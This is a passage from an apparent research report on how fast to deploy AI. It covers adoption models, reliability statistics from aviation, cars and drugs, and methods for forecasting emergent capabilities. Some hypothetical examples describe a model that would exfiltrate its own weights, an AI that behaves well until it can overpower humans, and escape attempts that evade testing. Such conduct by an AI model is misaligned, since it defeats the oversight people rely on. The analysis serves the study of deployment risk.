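The best-known economic model of whether to slow AI down has independent learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy in which each sector chooses when to switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is a probability $\mu$ that the new technology will bring a disaster, which would arrive at a random time, at a rate of $\lambda$ per year. After a disaster, every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to how powerful it has become, and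 some of these sectors cannot switch back. Society grows more confident with each year that passes without a disaster:

$$\dot{\mu} = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu).$$

Under these assumptions, gradual adoption is best, usually slow at first and faster later. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an initial disaster probability of 20%, an expected wait of 20 years if a disaster is coming, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back. The estimated probability of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and to about 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

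Solving their adoption rule with the same numbers shows that adoption of the faster-improving technology starts earlier, after about 9 years instead of 18, but finishes later. It finishes later because the technology would do more damage in a disaster as it becomes more powerful, and because so much of its value lies in the distant future that a few years' delay loses little of it. The second effect is unusually strong because the faster technology grows at 3.8% a year, close to the 4% discount rate, the rate at which the model marks down future benefits. The 60-year figure is therefore better read as an illustration than as advice.

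The result depends on the assumption that society learns at the same speed however many sectors adopt the technology. Waiting then gives up some output but does not slow learning. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, and they leave the study of experiments in a few sectors for later work.

Their belief equation also assumes that the probability $\mu$ does not depend on how powerful the technology is, even though its power keeps growing. This second assumption matters more for capability jumps, because it makes ten years without a disaster under weak AI count in full as evidence about the strong AI that follows. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether such evidence carries over. If it does so only in part, society should gain confidence more slowly than it does in the model, and the best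 path would be even slower.

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reverses the first assumption. In the first of two periods, a planner chooses a level of adoption $x$ between 0 and 1. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit $b$ and, if the AI is harmful, a larger damage $d$. The probability that the first period reveals the harm is also $x$, so the planner learns nothing without adoption and is certain to discover the harm only with full adoption.

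If the planner can withdraw the AI afterwards, the best choice is full adoption or none. Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt the AI only if the probability of harm were below 25%. With learning, adoption is worthwhile up to about 39%, because the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period in return for knowing what to do in the second.

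If the planner cannot reverse adoption, the payoff includes a learning term,

$$\delta\mu(d-b)\,x(1-x),$$

where $\delta$ is the weight on the second period. The term is greatest at $x = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Wider adoption makes it more likely that the planner discovers the harm, but leaves less that the planner can still hold back. With the same numbers and a 25% probability of harm, the planner adopts the AI at half scale, and above about 28% not at all. (The January 2024 draft contains algebraic slips in its formulas for these cases, so the figures here come directly from its payoff functions.) Learning makes an optimistic planner more cautious here, and a mildly pessimistic one bolder.

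Under Gans's assumption about detection, a pilot at one tenth of the scale in the release-wait-pilot example would reveal the danger only one time in ten, far below the 0.6 probability it needs. A larger pilot would be more likely to reveal the danger but would also do more harm, and a pilot of any size is worth less than never releasing the system. Gans's case for speed fits the harms he mainly discusses, such as misinformation, lost jobs and weaker cybersecurity, where the damage may be only a few times the benefit. It does not apply to a harm 20 times as large as the benefit.

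Much of the disagreement between the two models is about facts. Gans expects laboratory tests to work well where the process under study stays the same in real use, as with medicines, and badly where the effect depends on how people respond, as with AI in schools. Neither laboratory tests nor real use is a reliable way to learn about an AI's attempts to escape control, since an attempt may not occur in the laboratory and may succeed in real use.

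### Setting a pace

More recent models combine the two ways of learning. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass, but cannot scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it cares less than society does about the harm or gains more from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on scale that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and for a wide range of company motives.

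The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. If the company goes slower than the cap allows, it is because it has seen bad news or wants to keep the chance to stop. Society benefits from that restraint too, since it has more to lose. When the number of scale levels is finite, this is also the only such policy that the regulator would still have reason to follow later.

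The proof gives the form of the cap but not its level, which depends on what the regulator believes about the danger. It also assumes that harm rises smoothly from zero as the technology scales up, so a small first step always does little harm. Limiting how fast the number of users grows would do little about a system that could cause a catastrophe from inside one data centre.

Plaut's computer science paper *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) reaches a similar condition by studying an algorithm that may decline to act when one mistake could be irreparable. The algorithm experiments only where it can guarantee that an error would not be catastrophic, which in practice means situations fairly similar to familiar ones. Applied to AI releases, the same caution would rule out trials in the unfamiliar situations that a capability jump creates, where developers most need information. *Pilot Early,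 Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies deciding whether to buy AI, draws on earlier work according to which a true option must have a limit on its possible losses. A company that tries out a chatbot can limit what it spends on the trial, but the developer of a dangerous system may have no way to limit what other people lose.

In the example, the danger came to light by itself, but Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks how much safety research a developer must complete during a delay. He separates state hazard, the risk from each month of operating a model, from step hazard, the risk from each advance to a stronger one. Slower progress spreads the same advances over more months, so it adds state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged. Delay therefore makes the world safer only if researchers use the time to reduce both hazards.

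In his main scenario, a regulator wants to cap the risk of catastrophe at roughly 1% a month and to finish within 30 months, 12 more than a race at full speed would take. Without protection, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the developer puts all its computing power into safety, so the research needs at least 17 of the 30 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could meet both limits.

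He also examines a plan in which the developer does safety research first, then follows the original development path with the greater computing power available by then. At the lowest productivity for which both promises are kept under this plan, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, against 75% at full speed. These figures come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. But they show why a pause of fixed length is hard to evaluate, since the regulator has to decide before it knows whether a year, for example, could be ample or nearly useless.

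### Rivals, unknown odds and losses without a price

None of these pacing and adoption models includes a rival that reacts to the developer's choices. Li Gan represents the rival only as a deadline. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states racing to deploy AGI. Each state becomes safer by waiting, but has to compare the payoffs of deploying first and deploying second.

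A rival can make immediate release the better choice for the developer in the two-period example. Suppose a rival releases a system with the same possible flaw with probability $q$ if the developer waits. The developer then earns nothing and suffers the harm anyway. Waiting is worth $9(1-q) - 20q$ to the developer, which is better than the −2 from immediate release only if $q$ is below about 0.38. For the world as a whole, waiting remains better unless the rival is certain to release, because the total is the same whichever of them earns the benefits. An agreement between the two could therefore be worth more than better information.

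The probabilities are at least as uncertain as the rivals. Full release in the example breaks even at a danger of about 9%. At 5% it is worth 9, and waiting is worth 9.5. Waiting is therefore far better than full release at 10% but only slightly better at 5%, and nobody can tell which of those figures is right for a new AI system. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, to allow for lesser disasters. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove a guarantee that protects against a company's hidden knowledge and motives, but not against a regulator's mistaken starting estimate.

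Very large harms cause a different problem. If the harm in the example were above 990 instead of 200, even a pilot that always revealed the danger would be worse than never releasing the system. If the harm were infinite, any release with even a slight chance of disaster would be worth minus infinity, so a careful release would score no better than a reckless one. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage and output trade off one for one, and acknowledge that this may not hold for existential risk.

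Their planner also still manages the economy after the disaster, just as the developer in the example is still there in the second period. But after a failure on the first critical try, there might be no second choice to make. Li Gan reports the probability of catastrophe separately from what customers lose, so the model doesn't have to assign a value to catastrophe. The comparison stays meaningful however bad the catastrophe would be, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

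## Statistics: what trouble-free use can and cannot show

In the two-period example, a pilot was worth running only if it had more than a 0.6 chance of revealing a dangerous system. That chance depends on how often the system fails, how much use the pilot gets and whether anyone notices a failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose each use of a system fails with the same probability $p$, independently of every other use. The chance that $n$ uses all go well is then $(1-p)^n$. To get an upper bound on $p$ from a clean record, statisticians commonly look for the value at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

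$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$. This is the rule of three: after $n$ independent uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. For a chatbot with 300,000 failure-free conversations, the upper bound is about 1 in 100,000. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would average ten failures a day.

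*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. People easily misread it as a 95% chance that the system is safe. If a hundred different chatbots each failed on average once in 100,000 conversations, about five of them would still get through 300,000 without a failure.

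By the same formula, a pilot needs roughly $0.9/p$ uses to have a better than 0.6 chance of producing at least one failure. That is about 90,000 uses for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses, and 9 million for one that occurs once in 10 million.

### How much use it takes to prove high reliability

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate, to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles,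 or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to test for them.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) argues against waiting for near-perfect cars, because imperfect ones improve faster on the road and could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time. The two studies are compatible, since releasing something can be sensible without proof that it is safe. But the argument for early release relies on each crash doing only limited harm.

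Aircraft software has to be far more reliable still. A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for $t_0$ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

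$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t},$$

which is one half when $t = t_0$. So a thousand clean hours give only even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion clean hours take a billion clean hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

The formula also shows why a pilot without failures is weak evidence that a mass release will have none. If the next stage of a release involves a tenth as much use as all the earlier stages together, the chance that it brings no failure is 10/11, or 91%. If it involves ten times as much, the chance is 1/11, or 9%. Someone with good reasons to trust the system would put these chances higher, but those reasons would have to come from outside the pilot.

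Running many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for its first failure. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average for a failure, and those running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. An AI company running a million copies of a system with the same failure rate would wait a little over a year. But those copies would be serving the public, so the failure would happen in real use.

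Fixing faults also has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a military-style command and control system, in which engineers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The remaining faults are rare because frequent ones show up early. They cite data from some large systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and engineers can rule that out only by running the program for a long time afterwards.

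### Rofecoxib: a harm that looked ordinary

The rule of three assumes that people can tell a failure from a success, which they could not do with the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx). It went on sale in May 1999, and more than 80 million people took it. Its manufacturer withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Both are common among people who never took the drug, so no single case showed that rofecoxib was to blame.

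The first strong signal came in June 2000, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received the results of a trial in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that the difference was at first attributed to naproxen protecting the heart. The FDA prepared two reports on possible heart problems in February 2001, but according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* it required only precautions on the label. In September 2004 a trial against a placebo settled the matter by showing a raised risk after 18 months of treatment. The signal had taken about 13 months to appear and the withdrawal took more than four years after that, so most of the feedback latency was in diagnosis and decision.

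Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, looked at whether ordinary medical records could have revealed rofecoxib's cardiovascular harm sooner. They found 3,218 British patients who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure after starting the drug. For most of these patients, they compared rofecoxib use in the three months before the event with the same person's use in earlier periods. This comparison would have shown a raised risk two years after the drug went on sale. A second comparison, between the patients and similar users who had no such event, would have taken three years. After one year, its results were consistent with anything from a 94% lower risk to a risk more than four times as high.

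Moslemzadeh and colleagues knew which harm to look for, whereas a regulator in 2001 would have had many other suspicions to check. But their result shows that doctors' records can reveal harms that people seldom report. They cite an estimate that voluntary reporting misses over 90% of serious drug reactions.

People already make bad financial decisions and write insecure code without AI, so a chatbot that made both slightly more common might produce very few complaints. To detect the harm, a company would have to think of it beforehand and compare its users with similar people who don't use the chatbot or who use a different version.

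### How long a rare failure goes unnoticed

A failure that anyone would recognise can also stay hidden for a long time. Suppose it occurs once in 10 million sessions, the service has a million sessions a day, and people notice a tenth of the occurrences. The failure then happens every 10 days on average, but the company can expect to wait 100 days for the first detection, by which time about ten failures have occurred.

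The wait can easily be longer. Butler and Finelli give the probability of at least one failure within time $t$ as $1-e^{-Ktp}$, where $K$ is the number of uses per unit of time. If people notice only a share $d$ of the failures, the probability of at least one detection is

$$P_{\text{detect}}(t) = 1 - e^{-Ktpd}.$$

Over seven weeks, this comes to $1-e^{-0.49}$, or about 39%. Even after 200 days, there is a 14% chance that nobody has noticed anything. A company that replaced its model after seven weeks would therefore probably retire it without learning of the flaw, which the new model might share. (The next section covers how often the leading model changes.)

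| Sessions a day | Share of failures noticed | Expected days to first detection | Expected failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | one tenth | 100 | 10 |
| 1 million | one half | 20 | 2 |
| 100,000 | one tenth | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10 million | one tenth | 10 | 10 |

A smaller release delays the first detection but does not reduce the expected number of failures before it. That number depends only on the share of failures people notice, so reducing it requires better monitoring. A smaller release does reduce the number of failures expected between detection and repair. If one session in 10 million fails and a repair takes 10 days, a service with a million sessions a day can expect one more failure in that time, while a service a tenth of the size has only about a 10% chance of one.

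If a single failure does the full harm, each of the ten failures before the first detection is a catastrophe, and the company would probably not survive the first. That first failure has only a one in ten chance of being noticed, and noticing it would come too late to prevent the harm.

Near misses could improve these odds. Suppose that for every real failure there are 100 near misses with the same cause, and that people notice a tenth of those as well. The company would then have about a 91% chance of noticing a near miss before the first real failure. This is the best statistical argument for learning from deployment, because a company could find a catastrophic flaw in time. It holds only if near misses are much more common than the failure and someone recognises what they have seen.

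### Why AI breaks the assumptions

The formulas so far assume that the failure rate stays constant and that each use is independent of the others. These assumptions are reasonable approximations for some machines, but neither holds for AI systems.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that testing supports a claim about reliability only if the testers used the same version of the software. AI companies often replace their models, and after each replacement, some of the earlier trouble-free use no longer counts as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini describe how engineers in other fields stay confident in a system as they change it, by redesigning one weak part at a time and testing that part separately. This is much harder with a neural network, because training adjusts parameters that the model uses for many tasks. Training a model to code better, for example, may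 change how it responds to a request for medical advice.

A developer's past successes are also weaker evidence than they seem. If someone starts with no opinion about a method of building software and sees it succeed $n$ times out of $n$, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

After five models without a disaster, the formula gives a 1 in 7 chance that the sixth will cause one. Few people start with as little knowledge as the formula assumes, so this figure is too pessimistic for a minor update. But the formula also assumes that the models are alike, which makes the figure too optimistic for a model that can do much more than the previous five.

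Uses of a chatbot are not independent either. Thousands of students may paste in the same homework question, and one company's software may send the same instructions all day. If 300,000 clean conversations are really 3,000 groups of 100 near-copies, they count as only about 3,000 separate tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Failures can cluster for the same reason. A news event or a popular new tool might trigger a flaw in thousands of sessions on one day, after months in which nobody saw it.

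Dependence matters even more when one program is meant to catch another's mistakes. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that run once a second and vote on each output. Each fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance could be as high as about 1 in 100. Testers cannot easily tell which figure is right, because failures shared by two programs may be too rare to observe. An AI developer has the same problem when it uses one model to monitor another, especially if both learned from similar data.

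Littlewood and Strigini note that a program's reliability varies considerably from one user to another, because each gives it different inputs. Attackers look for the inputs that make it fail. A prompt that gets round a chatbot's safeguards may be so unusual that ordinary users would type it only once in 10 million sessions. Once someone publishes it, anyone can cause the failure at will, and the rate seen in ordinary use no longer predicts how often it will happen.

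Other failures need an ability or an opportunity that earlier use never offered. Let $q$ be the share of sessions in which a failure is possible at all, and $f$ the chance that it happens in one of those sessions. The overall failure rate is

$$p = qf,$$

and a clean record limits only the product. Suppose a model would copy its own weights to an outside computer whenever it could, so that $f$ is 1, but only one session in a million gives it the chance. A trial of 300,000 sessions has a 74% chance of containing no such session. The company then gives the model a new tool that creates the opportunity once in 1,000 sessions. The failure rate rises to 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the upper bound from the trial, although the model itself has not changed. Forecasts of a new model's behaviour from earlier users' traffic, which a later section discusses, cannot easily include opportunities that those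 users never gave it.

### What earlier evidence can add

Developers usually know something about a system before they release it. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this knowledge with the record of use. They start by assigning a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities together are called the prior, and developers update them as evidence comes in. But with few or no failures to learn from, the result depends heavily on the prior, and a seemingly harmless choice of prior can make an unproven system look safe.

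Zhao and colleagues deal with this through conservative Bayesian inference. They ask an assessor only for a belief that the assessor can defend, such as 90% confidence that a car meets its design target. They then calculate the result from the least favourable prior that fits this belief. If the target failure rate is $\epsilon$, the assessor's confidence in it is $\theta$, and the car has driven $n$ clean miles, the confidence that its failure rate is no higher than $p$ is at least

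$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}, \qquad p > \epsilon.$$

Good earlier evidence can greatly reduce the number of test miles needed. Suppose engineers designed a car to be 100 times safer than a human driver, and an assessor is 90% confident that they succeeded. The assessor then needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, so the driving only has to roughly double the odds. An assessor who is 10% confident starts with odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles.

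With this prior, no amount of trouble-free driving can support a claim that the car is better than its design target, because the assessor gave no reason to believe it might be. The prior also needs good evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple safety system without machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can check such a system by established methods. The closest equivalent for a chatbot or an AI agent is probably a restriction on what it can access, such as a blocked network connection.

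The same method shows how much the old version's record counts toward an updated one. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no less safe, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. That is more than the old version needed, because the assessor had 90% confidence in the old version's design but is only 80% sure that the new one is as good. A longer record for the old version helps at first but eventually makes things worse, because the assessor has more reason to worry that the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one is not. After a capability jump, a developer may have no sound basis for choosing between 80% and 99%.

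Conservative methods also need detailed records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. If a log counts failures without recording which kind they were, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Salako and Muhammad also treat results as only approximately independent, because one decision by the monitor affects the situations that follow. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) includes this doubt in the calculation by letting assessors state how confident they are that test results depend on each other.

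Salako and Muhammad describe related work by Bishop and colleagues that comes close to a statistical version of iterative deployment. Each stage of a release is based on a cautious prediction of how likely the cars are to run without failure for a limited period ahead. Few people are exposed while there is little evidence, and the predictions improve as failure-free use accumulates. This is a sensible way to introduce a car whose failure rate stays roughly the same from one stage to the next.

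Trouble-free use would not help identify an AI that behaves well only until it can win against humans. Such an AI and a safe one would produce the same clean record, so someone who thought an AI had a 10% chance of being dangerous in this way should still think so after a billion clean sessions.

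## Capability forecasts: do jumps give warning?

Developers can infer little about what a more capable model will do from trouble-free use of earlier ones, so they need some way to anticipate new abilities. An early-warning indicator is a measurement that changes early enough for someone to act before harm occurs. In AI, it could be a test score, a trend across many models, or a signal inside a single model during training.

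### What makes a warning useful

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, scores warnings about AI abilities much as meteorologists score weather forecasts. A forecaster watches a model in training and may raise the alarm once. The lead time is

$$t_{\text{lead}} = t_{\text{event}} - t_{\text{alarm}},$$

where the event is the moment the ability appears. If the alarm comes too late or not at all, the forecaster has missed the event. If it comes in a training run where the ability never appears, it is a false alarm.

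The lead time needed depends on the response. Two weeks is plenty of time to stop a training run, but not enough to build a safeguard that takes four months.

Developers usually have to accept more false alarms to get fewer misses. Suppose 10 of 200 models have a dangerous ability, and a test flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It catches nine dangerous models and misses one, but it also flags 19 harmless ones, so only about a third of its alarms are correct. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests with high precision (most alarms are correct) and high recall (most dangerous models are caught). This test has high recall but low precision. A company that paused for every alarm would pause needlessly about two times out of three and might soon raise the threshold. But if a missed model could cause an irreversible catastrophe, 19 needless pauses would be worth accepting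 to catch it.

A warning is also of little use if people wait until it comes to start arguing about the response. OpenAI chooses the scores that count as a warning before it runs the tests, and it ties each level of ability to safeguards. At the highest level, "Critical", its framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A group of OpenAI's leaders first judges from all the evidence whether a model has reached the level, so the response isn't automatic. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise recommends that, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers set capability thresholds before deployment and keep the means to roll back or shut down the system.

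Some of the agreed signals would come late. OpenAI lists a leading and a lagging indicator for AI that improves itself. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. After three months at that pace, the company would already have built three new generations.

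### Testing at set intervals

Developers can't test a model continuously during training, so they may test it each time its training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it) has grown by a fixed factor. They set the alarm below the dangerous level to allow for growth between tests. Suppose a developer tests after every fourfold increase in compute and sets the alarm at the level it expects a model to reach with a sixth of the compute needed for danger. In the worst case, the model falls just short of the alarm level at one test. At the next test it has four times the compute and triggers the alarm, still a factor of 1.5 short of the compute needed for danger. In general, if compute grows by a factor of $k$ between tests and the dangerous level takes $m$ times as much compute as the alarm level, the developer has a factor of at least $m/k$ left when the alarm triggers, provided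 it has estimated $m$ correctly.

That estimate can easily be wrong. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) compared families of models of different sizes. OpenAI's GPT-3 models began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ training operations, while Google's LaMDA models needed about $10^{23}$. A forecast for GPT-3 based on LaMDA would have put the ability at more than four times the training compute it actually took. An error of that size would reduce the sixfold margin to less than 1.5-fold, which is smaller than the fourfold interval between tests. The model could then pass both the alarm and the dangerous level before anyone tested it again.

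Smaller intervals help, but a developer also has to retest models periodically after training, because people keep finding better tools and prompts for them. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do. Its framework ties most tests to events. They cover every leading model planned for release, internal agents substantially more capable than earlier ones, and major changes in how people can use an existing model. OpenAI also tests a model during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. This works for dangers OpenAI expects, but a forecast may give no reason to test for an unexpected ability. Evaluation awareness can spoil even a well-timed test, as the next section discusses.

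### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. As model size increases, performance stays near the level of guessing and then rises steeply. Their examples include unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

Experts can misjudge why a model fails at a task. Even at its largest size, GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training method might be the cause. But Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type, later did much better than chance after training with about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, roughly eight times as many as GPT-3. A developer who accepted the earlier explanation would have had no reason to expect a larger model to gain the ability.

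In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability $a$, and it earns a point only if the whole answer is right. Its expected score is

$$s = a^{10}.$$

If a task has ten steps and counts as correct only when every step is right, models that successively halve their error rate on each step, from 40% to 20%, 10% and 5%, will score 0.6%, 11%, 35% and 60%. A scale that gave credit for each correct step would show steady improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they rescored some of the tasks more finely, the jumps disappeared.

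Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation but thought it incomplete, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which have no intermediate steps. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice scoring also hides progress, since the probability a model gives the correct option can rise for a long time before that option becomes the most likely one.

Even if the scoring creates the jumps, the danger may still arrive suddenly. A cyberattack that fails at its ninth step may do no harm, so the all-or-nothing score is the better measure of how much damage a model can do. The finer score is useful as a warning because it changes earlier, but it is hard to use it to predict when the danger will arrive. Wei and colleagues found that on six emergent tasks, small models were already giving higher probability to the correct answers while their accuracy stayed close to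 chance, but the researchers could not use this to predict when accuracy would rise sharply.

Charlie Snell and colleagues made progress on predicting the timing in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at smaller sizes than usual. They measured how far this threshold moved with different amounts of extra training and used that to estimate where it would lie with none. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models with up to four times as much training compute would have the ability. That is far enough ahead to cover one interval in the example of interval testing.

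Other attempts at prediction had mixed results. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) detected tiny improvements in small models, but could only fit curves to emergent tasks after the fact and did not claim to predict them. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), cites Ye and colleagues' finding that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable. All these methods start with an ability already chosen for study. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), there is still no theory of which tasks models will master simply by growing larger.

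### Forecasting one ability in small models

Howe made the most exacting recent attempt to forecast a specific ability. He trained tiny language models to repeat patterns. Such a model learns to recognise the beginning of a sequence it has seen once and copy what came next, using a circuit called an induction head. A simpler circuit, which looks back at the previous word, usually forms first, and Howe used it as the warning sign.

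In 30 models that differed only in their random starting point, the ability appeared between 5,650 and 7,400 steps into training. The simple circuit gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training before the ability appeared, and almost perfectly predicted which models would acquire it first. The models' overall error during training predicted the order equally well, but only about 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way and it was too late for a useful warning.

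Howe then held his forecasting rule fixed and tested it on new models. The rule gave a 300-step range in which the ability should appear, and was right for 10 out of 10 models with a different design and 9 out of 10 trained on a different artificial language. To count false alarms, he also trained models that could not acquire the ability. At first there were none. But when he made up a language in which looking back at the previous word was useful in itself, the simple circuit formed in all 10 of the blocked models and set off a false alarm in each. He removed these false alarms by also requiring a slight improvement in copying.

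Changing the learning rate or the batch size, two basic training settings, could more than double the gap between warning and ability. Across 80 runs, however, the warning came at a fairly stable point, after about 84% of the training needed for the ability to appear. This gives

$$t_{\text{event}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{alarm}}.$$

The rule also worked for five new models trained with a learning rate that Howe had not tried. Nobody has shown that it holds for large models. If it did, the warning for an ability that appeared on day 60 of a training run would come on about day 50. That would leave time to stop the run and look more closely, but hardly enough to develop a new safeguard.

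Howe does not claim that his method is ready for the most advanced models. Unlike induction heads, most dangerous abilities have no known precursor. A company may also train its largest model only once, so it has no similar models for measuring false alarms. His work is a single-author preprint, and he recorded his predictions in advance in his own public repository.

His other experiments concern grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly becomes able to solve new ones. A forecaster that Howe had tuned to avoid false alarms gave a long warning under the usual training method, but stopped working when he changed the method in ways that shifted when grokking occurred. A simpler signal still worked after the change but was prone to false alarms elsewhere. If a capability jump comes from a new training method, developers may therefore lose their best-tuned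 indicator when they need it.

Other work on grokking has found signals that come earlier but are less specific. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) measured how much the result of two training updates depended on their order. In one set of experiments, 12 runs had a jump, and the measure rose beforehand in 11 of them, with between half and nearly all of the training still to come. Only one run had no jump, which is too few to estimate the rate of false alarms. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) compared arithmetic tasks that led to grokking with others that did not, and found that the same measure distinguished them only in retrospect.

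*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) expresses the hope that researchers will one day find the level of training error at which abilities such as strategic planning tend to appear. Developers of large models could then watch for that level, but for now this is a proposal for research.

### Critical slowing down

A warning sign that worked without knowledge of the mechanism would avoid much of this difficulty. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for one because many natural systems change abruptly. A shallow lake can stay clear for years as nutrients run into it, then turn murky and stay murky even after the pollution falls back to its earlier level. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed evidence that, before such shifts, very different systems take longer and longer to recover from small disturbances, a symptom called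 critical slowing down.

The usual picture is a ball resting in a valley. As the valley becomes shallower, the ball rolls back more slowly after each push. If $\lambda$ is the rate at which a small disturbance changes, and is negative for a stable system, the recovery time is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\lambda|},$$

which grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero. Researchers can often see this without pushing the system themselves, because weather and other random events do it for them. In a simple model with constant random disturbances, an increase in the recovery time from 2 days to 10 makes each day's state more like the last. The correlation between successive days rises from 0.61 to 0.90, and the variance grows fivefold.

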